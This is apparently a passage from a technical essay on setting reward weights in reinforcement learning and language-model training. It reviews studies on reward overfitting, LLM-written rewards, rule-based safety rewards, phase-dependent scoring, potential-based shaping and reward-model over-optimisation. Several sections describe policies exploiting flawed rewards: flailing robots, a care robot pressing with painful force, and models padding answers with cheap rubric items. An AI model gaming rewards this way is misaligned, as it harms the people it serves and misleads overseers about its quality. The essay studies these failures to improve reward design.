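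Faulty rewards are a separate problem from overfitting, because no algorithm can fix a reward whose best policy is wrong. Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting among the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. They retrained agents with every reward these experts had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22 experts (68 percent), an earlier reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one of the algorithms.

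That test is fairly easy to fail. An expert counted as having overfitted even if the submitted reward was the best choice for two of the three algorithms, and a gap of 4 steps per 200-step episode was enough. The formal definition also requires the submitted reward to have been better under the expert's own settings, which the test left out. Some of the gaps were very large, however. One participant tried (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1) and finally submitted (−5, 15, 5, 100), in the order hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither. Under DDQN, the first gave about 138,000 steps without hunger and the second about 1,000. Dividing the second set by 100 gives (−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1), which is close to the first, so the size of the numbers is a likely cause. Multiplying a whole reward by 100 doesn't change which policy is best, but it can disrupt learning in an algorithm whose settings suit smaller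 numbers.

All the available algorithms could have learned from the true score, yet 97 percent of the experts added other rewards to guide the agent. Booth and colleagues recommend writing one reward that states the task and stays fixed, and a second that helps the algorithm learn. They treat the second as one of the algorithm's settings, to be tuned again when the algorithm changes. Their findings also support the premise of inverse reward design that the weights a designer writes are only evidence of what the designer wants.

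All of this evidence comes from one small grid with a known true score. A study of simulated arm movements found much less sensitivity to weights.

### Why do many weightings work elsewhere?

In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained more than 500 policies to control a simulated arm with 26 muscles. Their reward combined a bonus for completing the task, a penalty for distance from the target, and an optional penalty for muscular effort, each with its own weight. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. Without the effort penalty, every bonus weight they tried from 0.5 to 100 gave a 100 percent success rate. Changing the distance weight between 0.1 and 10 also made little difference.

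The two studies' results are easier to reconcile because they measured different things. Selder and colleagues counted successes after training, whereas the gridworld score also penalised slow learning. The weights did affect learning speed in the arm study, where training took 12 million steps to converge with a bonus of 8 and 24 million with a bonus of 100. Selder and colleagues also varied one weight at a time around a combination that already worked, while the gridworld experiment covered thousands of combinations, many of them poor.

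The bonus and the distance penalty are also compatible, because the arm has to approach a button to press it. The effort term conflicts with both. With three of the four formulas for effort, weights above 10 stopped the arm from completing the task. In another task, the arm had to follow a moving target and received the bonus at every moment its finger was inside the target. Bonus weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well there, but a weight of 8, which had been safe in the button task, made tracking worse. As in Hungry Thirsty, a reward that the agent can collect repeatedly needs more careful weighting than one it can collect once.

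Selder and colleagues turned these observations into guidelines and tested them on two new tasks. They used a large bonus of 30 for typing, where a correct key press ends the attempt, and a small bonus of 1 for parking a remote-controlled car, where the bonus repeats. Typing errors stayed within 10 percent of characters, and the car reached its target every time. The guidelines therefore worked on both new tasks, although the weights changed.

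### What happens when language models do the tuning?

Language models can now run the whole trial-and-error loop of reward design. Typically, a model reads a description of the task and writes several rewards as code. The system trains a policy with each, keeps the best reward, and gives the model statistics on how that reward's terms behaved so it can write an improved version. *A BIRD's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs such methods under matched conditions on simulated robots. In one round of Eureka, one such method, the model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89 percent of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

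Later rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the model mainly adjusted their coefficients, much as human designers do. The benchmark study also measured the distance between each round's best reward and the environment's reference reward, ignoring differences that cannot affect the best policy. On ten manipulation tasks, the average distance rose slightly over five rounds for all four methods. It fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. Closeness to the reference also didn't predict which rewards would produce good policies. These results fit the idea that tuning finds rewards that suit the learning algorithm, but they don't prove overfitting, because a reward can differ from the reference and still produce good policies in other contexts.

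BIRD's main test of transfer concerns the procedure for finding rewards, since each new task gets a new reward. The team switched on 30 design choices one at a time, some from published methods and some of their own, and measured the effect on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- testing each policy as it stood when its own reward peaked, instead of at the end of training
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
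- judging rewards by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of its work

More elaborate ideas, such as keeping a large population of rewards, showed no clear benefit across tasks.

The team then built a new method by adding five simple choices to an existing one, after trying 24 configurations on four tasks. A second version differed only in the signal it used to rank rewards. The two versions ranked first and second across 21 tasks, ahead of six published methods, and kept those ranks when the team excluded every task used in development. A short search on a few tasks can therefore produce a method that generalises, at least within simulated robotics. The team didn't vary the language model that wrote the rewards, so the method may depend on that model.

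However, a high score didn't guarantee good behaviour, and better tuning can't correct for what the score leaves out. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated whether each robot had done the task and whether it had done it naturally. On a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned at least 75 percent of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, with the robots flailing instead of walking or crawling. Two hand-written policies earned similar rewards by hopping backwards and by rocking on the spot, so the reference reward was at fault, not only the training. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

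### Tuning against preferences instead of training runs

A designer can also check weights without training a policy. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's choices between pairs of recorded runs. Leaving ties aside, the coefficient is the number of pairs where the reward and the person agree minus the number where they disagree, divided by the total. Agreement on 12 of 15 pairs gives (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. Because the recordings already exist, the designer gets the result immediately, and the quirks of a learning algorithm can't affect it.

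Eleven practitioners set the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. They watched 15 pairs of recorded runs and saw an expert's preferences. After each change to the weights, all of them saw the total reward for both runs in every pair, and six also saw the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents with each person's final weights. The agents landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts when the practitioner had seen the coefficient and in 20 percent otherwise. Those who saw the coefficient also reported a 30 percent lower workload, although they changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

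The difference in landings was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups had six and five people. The study didn't compare the weights across several algorithms, so we don't know whether these weights would overfit less than weights tuned on training runs. Fifteen comparisons are too few to determine eight weights, and someone could overfit the weights to the recordings. The coefficient is probably most useful for rejecting bad weights early.

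In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote the terms and weights of rewards for a racing game, and the system discarded the rewards that agreed least with earlier preferences before training on the rest. Each trial policy trained for 300 epochs (fixed blocks of training) and the final one for 1,500, the kind of change that Knox and colleagues worried about. The final agents were still competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level agent with a reward that experts had refined over a long period, so a reward chosen in short runs can hold up in a longer one.

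### Hand-set and fitted weights in OpenAI's safety training

If a developer has examples of good and bad responses, a program can fit the weights to them. OpenAI compared fitted with hand-set weights in an early use of rubric-like rewards for language models, which Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. A language model estimated the probability that each of about twenty statements was true of a response, for example that it contained an apology or judgemental language. The total reward was

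R = R_help + Σₖ wₖ φₖ

where R_help is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and φₖ is the estimated probability or a combination of several. For each prompt, the team generated four responses of known order, such as a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with forbidden content. The program then looked for weights that put the total reward of the better response in each pair at least 1 point above that of the worse. If R_help scored a perfect refusal at 2 and a harmful answer at 3, the weighted rules had to favour the refusal by at least 2.

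For the hand-set version, the researchers gave four classes of responses evenly spaced weights: 1 for ideal responses, 1/3 for acceptable ones with flaws of style, −1/3 for unacceptable or illogical ones, and −1 for forbidden content. They also tried weights ten times as large. The table shows the results on new prompts. Its first two columns follow the description in the paper's text, because two column headings in the appendix seem to be swapped.

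| Weights on the rules | Responses free of forbidden content | Acceptable requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Hand-set | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

Hand-set weights gave a somewhat safer model that refused more acceptable requests. The standard errors in the first two columns are between 0.5 and 1.6 points, so the first two rows differ little except in style. The best trade-off depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with a needless refusal. All three models refused far fewer acceptable requests than a model trained on human safety labels, which answered only 75.3 percent of them.

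The last two rows have the same ratios between the rule weights but very different refusal styles. Multiplying the rule weights by ten without changing R_help gave the rules more influence relative to helpfulness. Fitting automatically accounts for the scale of R_help, so the fitted weights are specific to one helpfulness model. A developer who replaces that model should fit the weights again, which takes a few minutes on a laptop. The new prompts in this test came from the same categories of request as the training prompts, so the comparison provides little evidence of how either kind of weighting performs under a larger shift.

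### Why equal weights can beat fitted ones

Statisticians and psychologists have studied a similar choice in prediction for decades. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Dawes contrasted "proper" linear models, whose weights give the best possible predictions on the data at hand, with "improper" ones, whose weights are set some other way. The simplest improper model gives every predictor the same weight. Dawes reported that equal weights were quite robust and predicted numerical outcomes better than expert intuition did.

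One of his examples, which Harford (2026) retells in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex, with no fitted weights. In a colleague's data, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's summary that equal weights are likely to match regression on new cases, and that more recent research found them often superior.

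The explanation is that fitted weights contain estimation error and equal weights contain bias. Suppose two uncorrelated predictors, each with a variance of 1, have true weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the outcome also contains random noise with a variance of 1. Regression on n cases has to estimate two weights. Each adds about 1/n to the average squared error on new cases, for a total of 2/n. An equal weighting has only one number to estimate, the shared weight, which adds 1/n. But the best shared weight is 0.5, so both weights are wrong by 0.1 however much data there is, and this adds 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Equal weights predict better if

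0.02 + 1/n < 2/n

which holds for fewer than 50 cases. With more predictors, regression has more weights to estimate and its disadvantage in small samples grows.

Correlated predictors strengthen the case for equal weights, especially if the correlation later disappears. The table gives each method's extra squared error at correlations of 0 and 0.8.

| Correlation in the sample | Correlation in new data | Fitted, n = 20 | Equal, n = 20 | Fitted, n = 200 | Equal, n = 200 |
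| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.023 |

The sample mainly determines the sum of the two predictors' weights, as with the two sensors in Lavaland. Regression may put too much weight on one predictor and too little on the other. These errors largely cancel, but only while the predictors stay correlated.

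To use equal weights, someone must know whether each predictor is positively or negatively related to the outcome and put all the predictors on comparable scales. Equal weights also do badly when the predictors aren't equally important. If the true weights are 1 and 0, the bias rises from 0.02 to 0.5, and regression is better with any sample of more than a few cases. Lunar Lander has this problem because its standard weights differ so much in size that, according to Muslimani and colleagues, uniform weights don't work.

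A small error in a weight can also matter more in a reward than in a prediction, because it can change which behaviour earns the most, as happened to the agent that stayed at the water. The amount of evidence behind a set of weights matters for rewards as it does for predictions. Mu and colleagues fitted about twenty weights per type of response and found that roughly 300 prompts for each type, with four responses per prompt, were enough for a low error rate. The experts in the gridworld study tried an average of 4.1 reward functions before settling on four numbers, and the outcome of each training run depended partly on chance.

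## Does it help to change the weights by phase or on a schedule?

The best weights may change over the course of a task, and weights that help an untrained policy may hold back a skilled one. Some developers therefore tie the weights to the phase of the task, so that a chess program scores its king's position differently in the opening and the endgame. Others use a training schedule, for example by raising the weight on brevity after the first thousand updates. Adaptive methods measure progress during training and shift weight towards the criteria that seem to need it.

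Phase-based and scheduled weights look flexible, but they are still fixed functions. The developer chooses a rule in advance:

R = Σₖ wₖ(z) rₖ

where z is the phase of the task or the training step. With three criteria and two phases, this is the same as a fixed weighting of six criteria, each of which counts in only one phase. The rule also assumes that phases arrive when and as they did during tuning. Suppose a small model learns to answer correctly within 1,000 updates, and the developer schedules the brevity weight to rise at that point. On harder problems, the model might still get most answers wrong after 1,000 updates, and the schedule would start shortening its reasoning too early. A stronger model might have been ready after 200.

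### What happens at a phase boundary?

The computer scientist Hans Berliner ran into another problem with phases in the 1970s while building BKG, a backgammon program. BKG chose each move by scoring the positions it could reach, at first with a single weighted sum of features. In *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon*, Berliner (1977) explains that this sum could express how useful a feature was in general, but not in specific circumstances. He therefore sorted positions into classes and gave each class its own weighted sum.

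Play improved significantly, but BKG handled the transitions badly. It tended to keep containing the opponent's pieces even when it could switch to a race in which it was ahead, because the scoring for races gave little value to containment. It also avoided passing through a briefly dangerous position to reach a better class unless it had no safe alternative.

If the score jumps at a boundary between phases and the program can influence when it crosses, it will cross early when the jump raises its score and delay when the jump lowers it. Berliner (1979) named this the blemish effect in *On the Construction of Evaluation Functions for Large Domains*. His example is a chess program that scores positions higher with its king in the centre during the endgame and near a corner before then. The endgame begins when the material on the board falls below a threshold. If the king is in a corner, the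 program may avoid exchanging pieces so that the position still counts as a middle game. In a fuller example on the website *Backgammon AI*, White moves a rook to avoid an exchange, but the move strengthens Black's rook and doesn't prevent the endgame.

Suppose a cornered king is worth +1 pawn before the endgame and −1 pawn during it, and the endgame begins when material falls below 20 points. An exchange that takes the total from 21 to 19 then lowers the score by 2 pawns, and the program will accept almost any smaller loss to avoid it. Berliner's remedy is to vary the coefficient smoothly. If the value of a cornered king falls in a straight line from +1 at 40 points of material to −1 at zero, the same exchange lowers the score by only 0.1 pawns. The total fall is still 2 pawns, but no single exchange causes much of it, and the incentive to move the king towards the centre grows gradually.

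Berliner used the term "application coefficients" for variables that change slowly from move to move, such as the stage of the game. His other solution was to freeze a variable at its value in the current position, so that no move under consideration could change it. Freezing a variable also prevents a more extreme failure. If a program must minimise suffering, defined as the intensity of pain times its duration, and can control the duration, it may recommend suicide.

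The new version of BKG solved 66 percent of 77 textbook problems, while the old one had solved 45 percent of the 74 it could attempt. When the two versions played each other, the old one won only 36 percent of the points. Berliner had also added backgammon knowledge between the two versions, so smoothness may not explain the whole gain. Berliner (1980) argues in *Making Judgments* that functions built on these principles tend to outperform hand-coded rules for separate cases as a domain grows.

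Separate weights for each phase can also work if the scores share a common scale. The 1977 program did a version of this. It picked the best move within each class, then compared those moves by their estimated chances of winning. Buro (1995), in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*, fitted weights for the board game Othello to a large number of classified positions, so that a score had the same meaning in every phase. Moving from one phase to another then doesn't artificially raise or lower the score.

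A policy trained by reinforcement learning can exploit even weights that change smoothly, because rewards add up over time. Suppose a coding agent earns 0.1 for each file it reads before its first edit and 1 for passing the tests at the end. Twenty unnecessary reads earn 2, twice the reward for passing the tests. Making the reading bonus fade smoothly as the agent edits more code wouldn't help, because the agent could keep reading while the bonus was high.

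### Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

The reading bonus would be harmless if the agent had to pay it back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into an exact condition. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward, where γ is the discount factor. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of these additions is

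[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero when the task ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change where it started, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change. In the coding example without discounting, a potential of 0.1 per file read would still add 2 to the reward over twenty reads, but the agent would lose that 2 when the task ends.

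Ng and colleagues also show that the condition is necessary. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change that doesn't meet it may make a worse policy look best, unless the change only multiplies the whole reward by a positive number.

The derivation makes no assumption about how the environment responds to actions, so it still holds when the environment changes. A developer can double the weight on a potential-based term, or move it to a new environment, without changing which policy is best, though a poor choice of potential can still slow learning. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017) studies rewards with several criteria, and the same argument applies there. If each criterion gets its own potential-based term, each criterion's total reward shifts by a constant and the trade-offs between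 policies stay the same.

The potential can even change over time. If the addition at step t is

γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t)

the terms cancel as before, because the potential that the agent receives on entering a state is the one it gives up on leaving. Multiplying an ordinary shaping term by a changing weight breaks this. Suppose there is no discounting and the weight falls from 1 to 0.6 during a run. An agent that gains one unit of potential early and loses it late receives 1, pays back 0.6 and keeps 0.4. To preserve the guarantee, the developer has to apply the changing weight to the potential itself.

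### How did OpenAI Five use time and training schedules?

OpenAI Five learned the team game Dota 2 by playing against itself, and in 2019 it became the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that each of the five characters earned 5 for a win. Smaller rewards and penalties encouraged useful play during the game, such as 0.006 per unit of gold gained and −1 for dying.

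Heroes become much stronger during a game, so the late stages produce larger rewards, and training would have concentrated on them. To correct this, the team multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. The factor is 0.6 after 10 minutes and 0.10 after 45, about the length of a normal game. The exchange rate between gold and victory therefore changes tenfold. Before adjustments for teammates and opponents, a win is worth about 830 units of gold to a hero at the start and about 8,300 after 45 minutes.

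The factor changes smoothly, and no hero can speed up or slow down the clock. But the formula is based on a certain pace of hero growth, so if a game update made heroes grow twice as fast, the same factor would correct too little. The game's publisher released new versions during the ten months of training. The team made only minor adjustments to the reward and found that its initial choices worked fairly well. This is some evidence that the reward still worked after small shifts, although the agent also kept training after each change. The victories depended on the whole system, so they don't show how much the time scaling contributed.

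Berner and colleagues modelled their rewards loosely on potentials, but say that the guarantee does not apply to these rewards. One reason is that a hero who spends or loses gold keeps the reward for it, so repeatedly gaining and losing gold would increase the total reward. In a small experiment, they removed the intermediate rewards and trained only on winning or losing. The agent still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, but it needed much more experience and seemed to play less effectively early in the game.

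OpenAI Five also had a weight on a training schedule. Called team spirit and written τ, it set how far heroes shared their rewards:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where ρᵢ is the hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average. The team ultimately wanted τ = 1, but a lower value gave each hero clearer feedback on its own fighting skills early in training. They raised τ from 0.3 to 0.8 in one long run and from 0.3 to 1.0 in another. A schedule that ends at the intended reward is relatively safe, because bad timing mainly slows learning. A schedule that ends at some other trade-off has no such protection.

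### Do adaptive methods beat tuned fixed weights?

This question came up earlier in multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once. Training usually minimises a weighted sum of the errors on each task, and researchers had proposed many methods that rebalance the tasks during training. Two studies from 2022 found that these methods added little.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tested the simplest fixed weighting, a plain sum. No specialised method consistently beat it on three image benchmarks or on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks. On 50 robot tasks, training took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with three of the specialised methods. The plain sum did need standard techniques against overfitting and, for the robots, careful normalisation of the rewards. Kurin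 and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods looked better in earlier work partly because they also reduce overfitting.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into French and one other language. They varied the fixed weight on French from 10 to 90 percent and compared the results with those of five specialised multi-task methods. With Chinese or German as the other language, the results of all five methods fell on the Pareto front traced by the fixed weights. In most of the runs they examined, the dynamic weights barely changed.

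French had 67 times as many training examples as Romanian, and a fixed split of about 30 to 70 gave the best test results for both languages. The specialised methods stayed near equal weights and did significantly worse on new text. However, that split suited one pair of datasets, and finding it took a sweep, which adaptive methods are supposed to make unnecessary.

Xin and colleagues also found that the learning rate can distort such comparisons. Varying it across three widely spaced values changed the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. An adaptive method can therefore appear better because the learning rate happens to suit it.

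### Two ways to adapt the weights of a language model

Lu and colleagues revisited the question for language models in 2025, partly because of the claim that fixed weights miss parts of the Pareto front, though that claim holds only under extra conditions. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Their three fixed baselines weighted these rewards, in that order, at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 (accuracy-focused), equally, or at 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 (efficiency-focused).

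The hypervolume method keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The hypervolume is the volume of score combinations that at least one saved policy matches or beats. The more the latest policy enlarges it, the higher the factor. All criteria get the same factor, so their relative weights never change.

Lu and colleagues tried this method with each of the three weightings under three training algorithms. It beat the corresponding fixed weighting on all three criteria in four of the nine comparisons and did worse on at least one criterion in the other five. Three of the nine used GRPO, which normally cancels any factor common to all rewards, so the differences there may be mostly variation between runs.

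The gradient-based method does change the weights. For each criterion it computes the gradient ∇Jₖ, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise that criterion's average score fastest. It then updates the weights by

Iₖ = ∇Jₖ · Σⱼ ∇Jⱼ

wₖ ← wₖ exp(ηIₖ / μ)

and rescales them to sum to one. Here η is the learning rate and μ limits the size of the change. A criterion gains weight if improving it also improves the others, or if its own gradient is large. In training, the weight on conciseness soon fell from one third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

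The gradient-based method matched or beat all three fixed weightings on every criterion under GRPO and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. Under RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group, the efficiency-focused weights gave higher accuracy than the gradient-based method (0.830 against 0.820).

Results for the fixed baselines also varied greatly with the training settings. The tests of the gradient-based method used a falling learning rate and effectively disabled clipping, which limits the size of policy updates. The tests of the hypervolume method used a constant learning rate and normal clipping. The table gives accuracy, response length in tokens, and clarity, averaged over the best checkpoints of each run.

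| Algorithm | Gradient-based weights | Equal fixed weights, same settings | Equal fixed weights, settings of the hypervolume tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 | 0.830 / 861 / 0.960 | 0.832 / 687 / 0.935 |
| REINFORCE | 0.802 / 1,202 / 0.868 | 0.760 / 1,336 / 0.850 | 0.798 / 872 / 0.994 |
| RLOO | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 | 0.820 / 847 / 0.937 | 0.820 / 720 / 0.940 |

Under REINFORCE, equal fixed weights with the other settings came within 0.004 of the adaptive method's accuracy, and the answers were clearer and 27 percent shorter. Under GRPO, the efficiency-focused weights with those settings scored 0.837 / 650 / 0.970, almost the same as the adaptive result. Much of the adaptive method's apparent advantage may therefore come from the settings, as Xin and colleagues' results would suggest. All three baselines also gave conciseness a weight of at least 0.25, so none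 resembled the weights the adaptive method arrived at.

The settings don't explain everything. Lu and colleagues ran further tests with the same constant learning rate for all methods, and the gradient-based method still gave the best overall trade-off in a task that required correct and secure database code. Gains were limited on two other open models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter answers consistently came with lower accuracy.

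### COVER and the covariance between rewards

In 2026, Lu and Jiang, who had both worked on the gradient-based method, tested it again on smaller models. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, it reached a final accuracy of 0.361, compared with 0.359 for equal fixed weights. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the two methods scored within 0.02 of each other on every criterion.

Lu and Jiang also derived a rule for when a weighted sum improves a given criterion. For a small update of size η,

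change in average rₘ ≈ η × Cov(rₘ, R)

where R is the total reward, and the covariance is taken across responses to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. Accuracy rises only if more accurate responses also tend to have higher total rewards.

The sign of this covariance can change on new prompts. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.4 and brevity 0.6, half the answers are brief, and all the wrong answers are brief. If 80 percent of answers are correct, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.16 − 0.6 × 0.10 = +0.004, so accuracy slowly improves. On harder problems where only 60 percent are correct, it is 0.4 × 0.24 − 0.6 × 0.20 = −0.024, and the same weights make accuracy worse.

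Their method, COVER, keeps a running average of a similar covariance for each criterion. It replaces the total reward in that covariance with the number by which the update scales each response. When the average is below a target, COVER raises that criterion's weight in proportion to the shortfall. It never lowers a weight, though a criterion's share of the total weight shrinks when other weights grow. The table shows the effect of different targets for accuracy on the mathematics task.

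| Target | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final conciseness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (equal weights) | 0.358 | 0.149 | 33% | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 0.351 | 0.165 | 38% | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 0.389 | 0.128 | 46% | 0.946 |
| 0.40 | 0.435 | 0.101 | 74% | 0.859 |

The measured covariance usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16, so a target of 0.15 had little effect. The run never reached targets of 0.20 or more, so with those targets COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step. COVER's most successful setting therefore behaved much like a schedule that steadily shifts weight to accuracy, and a fixed weighting might have done as well. Training on accuracy alone ended at 0.535, with responses averaging 505 tokens, compared with 189 for COVER at its highest target. This leaves a wide range of weightings to explore between equal weights and accuracy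 alone.

An experiment on IFEval gives better evidence that timing matters. Lu and Jiang took the average weights that COVER had used and held them fixed for a whole run. Constraint following scored 0.676, compared with 0.714 under COVER, a difference of about twice the variation between runs. Conciseness was also lower, although helpfulness was higher. But none of the fixed weightings they tried gave constraint following more than 35 percent of the weight, so this wasn't a full sweep either.

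COVER worked best when a criterion declined gradually. In a programming task, it raised the final pass rate from 0.424 to 0.475 but reduced conciseness. It did not prevent a sudden collapse in a summarisation task, where coverage of the reference summary fell from about 0.24 to 0.05 with or without it. The best target also depended on the model. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, only a target of 0.10 reliably helped. A target of 0.40, the best for the small model, left accuracy at 0.16 after 210 steps, compared with 0.31 for equal weights. Developers using COVER have to choose a target instead of fixed weights, and that target can also fail to transfer.

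### Were the adaptive methods tested outside their training domain?

Neither Lu and colleagues nor Lu and Jiang tested whether adaptive weights produce a policy that copes better with new prompts. Both used several datasets, but they trained a new policy on each one and tested it on problems from the same source. Their results show that the algorithms can run in more than one domain. The weights also stop adapting when training stops, so they can't respond to a shift after deployment.

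Continued training on new data would let the weights adjust, but they would start from values that reflect the old data. In one of Lu and Jiang's safety experiments, responses scored 0.999 for harmlessness even before training. The score hardly varied, so its covariance was close to zero, and COVER raised its weight at every step, from 0.33 to 2.25. By the end, harmlessness had about 70 percent of the total weight but almost no effect on training. If new prompts led to more harmful responses, harmlessness would suddenly dominate the reward. A developer might welcome this for harmlessness, but the same could happen with any criterion that nearly every response already meets, such as correct formatting.

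## What happens when a model is trained hard against fixed weights?

The policy-induced shift described in the first section moves a model towards responses on which nobody has checked the reward. Training makes high-scoring responses more common. Some score highly because they are good and others because the reward overestimates their quality, and the training algorithm can't distinguish between them.

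Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller proxy models to imitate it, and then trained policies against the proxies. As a policy's proxy score rose, the gap between that score and the gold model's score grew. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and many still study it with gold models.

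### How large can the error become?

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive an upper limit on the error in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Let e be the learned reward minus the true reward for a response, with both rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The drift penalty is the same under either reward, so it cancels, leaving the average of e over the trained policy's responses.

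The developer knows something about e only on the reward model's training data. To use that knowledge, let ρ be the probability of a prompt and response under the trained policy divided by their probability in the training data. Then

average of e under the policy = average of ρe over the training data

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares:

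|average of e under the policy| ≤ √(average of ρ²) × √(average of e²)

Both averages on the right are over the training data. The last factor is the reward model's root-mean-square error on that data. Tang and colleagues call the other factor the coverage coefficient, C. It equals 1 if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that were rare in the training data.

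Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.1, and training raises the share of the model's answers that are long lists of possible illnesses from 1% to 50%. Then ρ is 50 for the lists and about 0.5 for everything else, the average of ρ² is 0.01 × 50² + 0.99 × 0.505² = 25.3, and C is about 5. The error could be as large as 0.5, so a policy with an apparent reward of 0.9 might have a true reward of 0.4.

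The error can come very close to this limit. If the reward model is exactly right about ordinary answers but gives every list full marks when it deserves none, its mean squared error is 0.01 × 1² = 0.01, which matches the assumed root-mean-square error of 0.1. Its average error on the trained policy's responses is 0.5. A reward model with the same root-mean-square error could also be harmless if it is wrong by 0.1 on every response but equally often too high and too low, because the errors nearly cancel.

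The bound is loose in most cases because it assumes that the errors are concentrated in the responses the policy shifts towards and all have the same sign. But training favours overrated responses, so the worst case is more plausible than it would be in ordinary prediction.

Long responses make the bound looser still. Suppose the reference chooses evenly between two words at each of 200 positions, and the trained policy picks one of them 60 percent of the time. The average of ρ² is only 1.04 for one position, but it is 1.04²⁰⁰, or about 2,550, for the whole response. C is then about 50 and the bound is 5, even though no error can exceed 1. Developers usually can't calculate the bound, since comparisons between responses can't be used to calculate the mean squared error.

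Its main use is to show how different shifts combine. Tang and colleagues prove that C is at most a factor for the change in prompts times a factor for the change in policy. If medical questions made up 10 percent of prompts in training but make up 50 percent in use, the prompt factor is 1.67. Multiplying the policy factor of 5 by this raises the limit on the error from 0.5 to 0.84.

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) show in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* that, for a simplified two-layer network, lowering the drift coefficient β brings the policy closer to the highest rewards but also magnifies the reward model's errors, so only a limited range of β values is suitable. By the exp(R/β) formula from the first section, overrating a response by 0.1 at a β of 0.02 makes it e⁵, or about 148, times as likely relative to the others. A small average error on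 the reference's responses therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy.

### Why does a weighted sum favour cheap criteria?

The same derivation applies to a rubric if e is the rubric score minus the true quality of the answer. With a rubric, it is also possible to predict where the policy will look for extra reward. If the policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ and all weights are positive, its expected reward is

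Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Raising pᵢ by 0.1 always adds the same amount to the reward, however hard the criterion is and whatever else the answer contains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares a correct decision about whether a patient needs urgent care with a reminder to drink water. If the two criteria have equal weights, they earn equal rewards, but a small model often gets the clinical reasoning for the decision wrong, while almost any model can write the reminder. The policy can therefore gain reward fastest by adding reminders, and enough of them offset the reward lost to a wrong decision.

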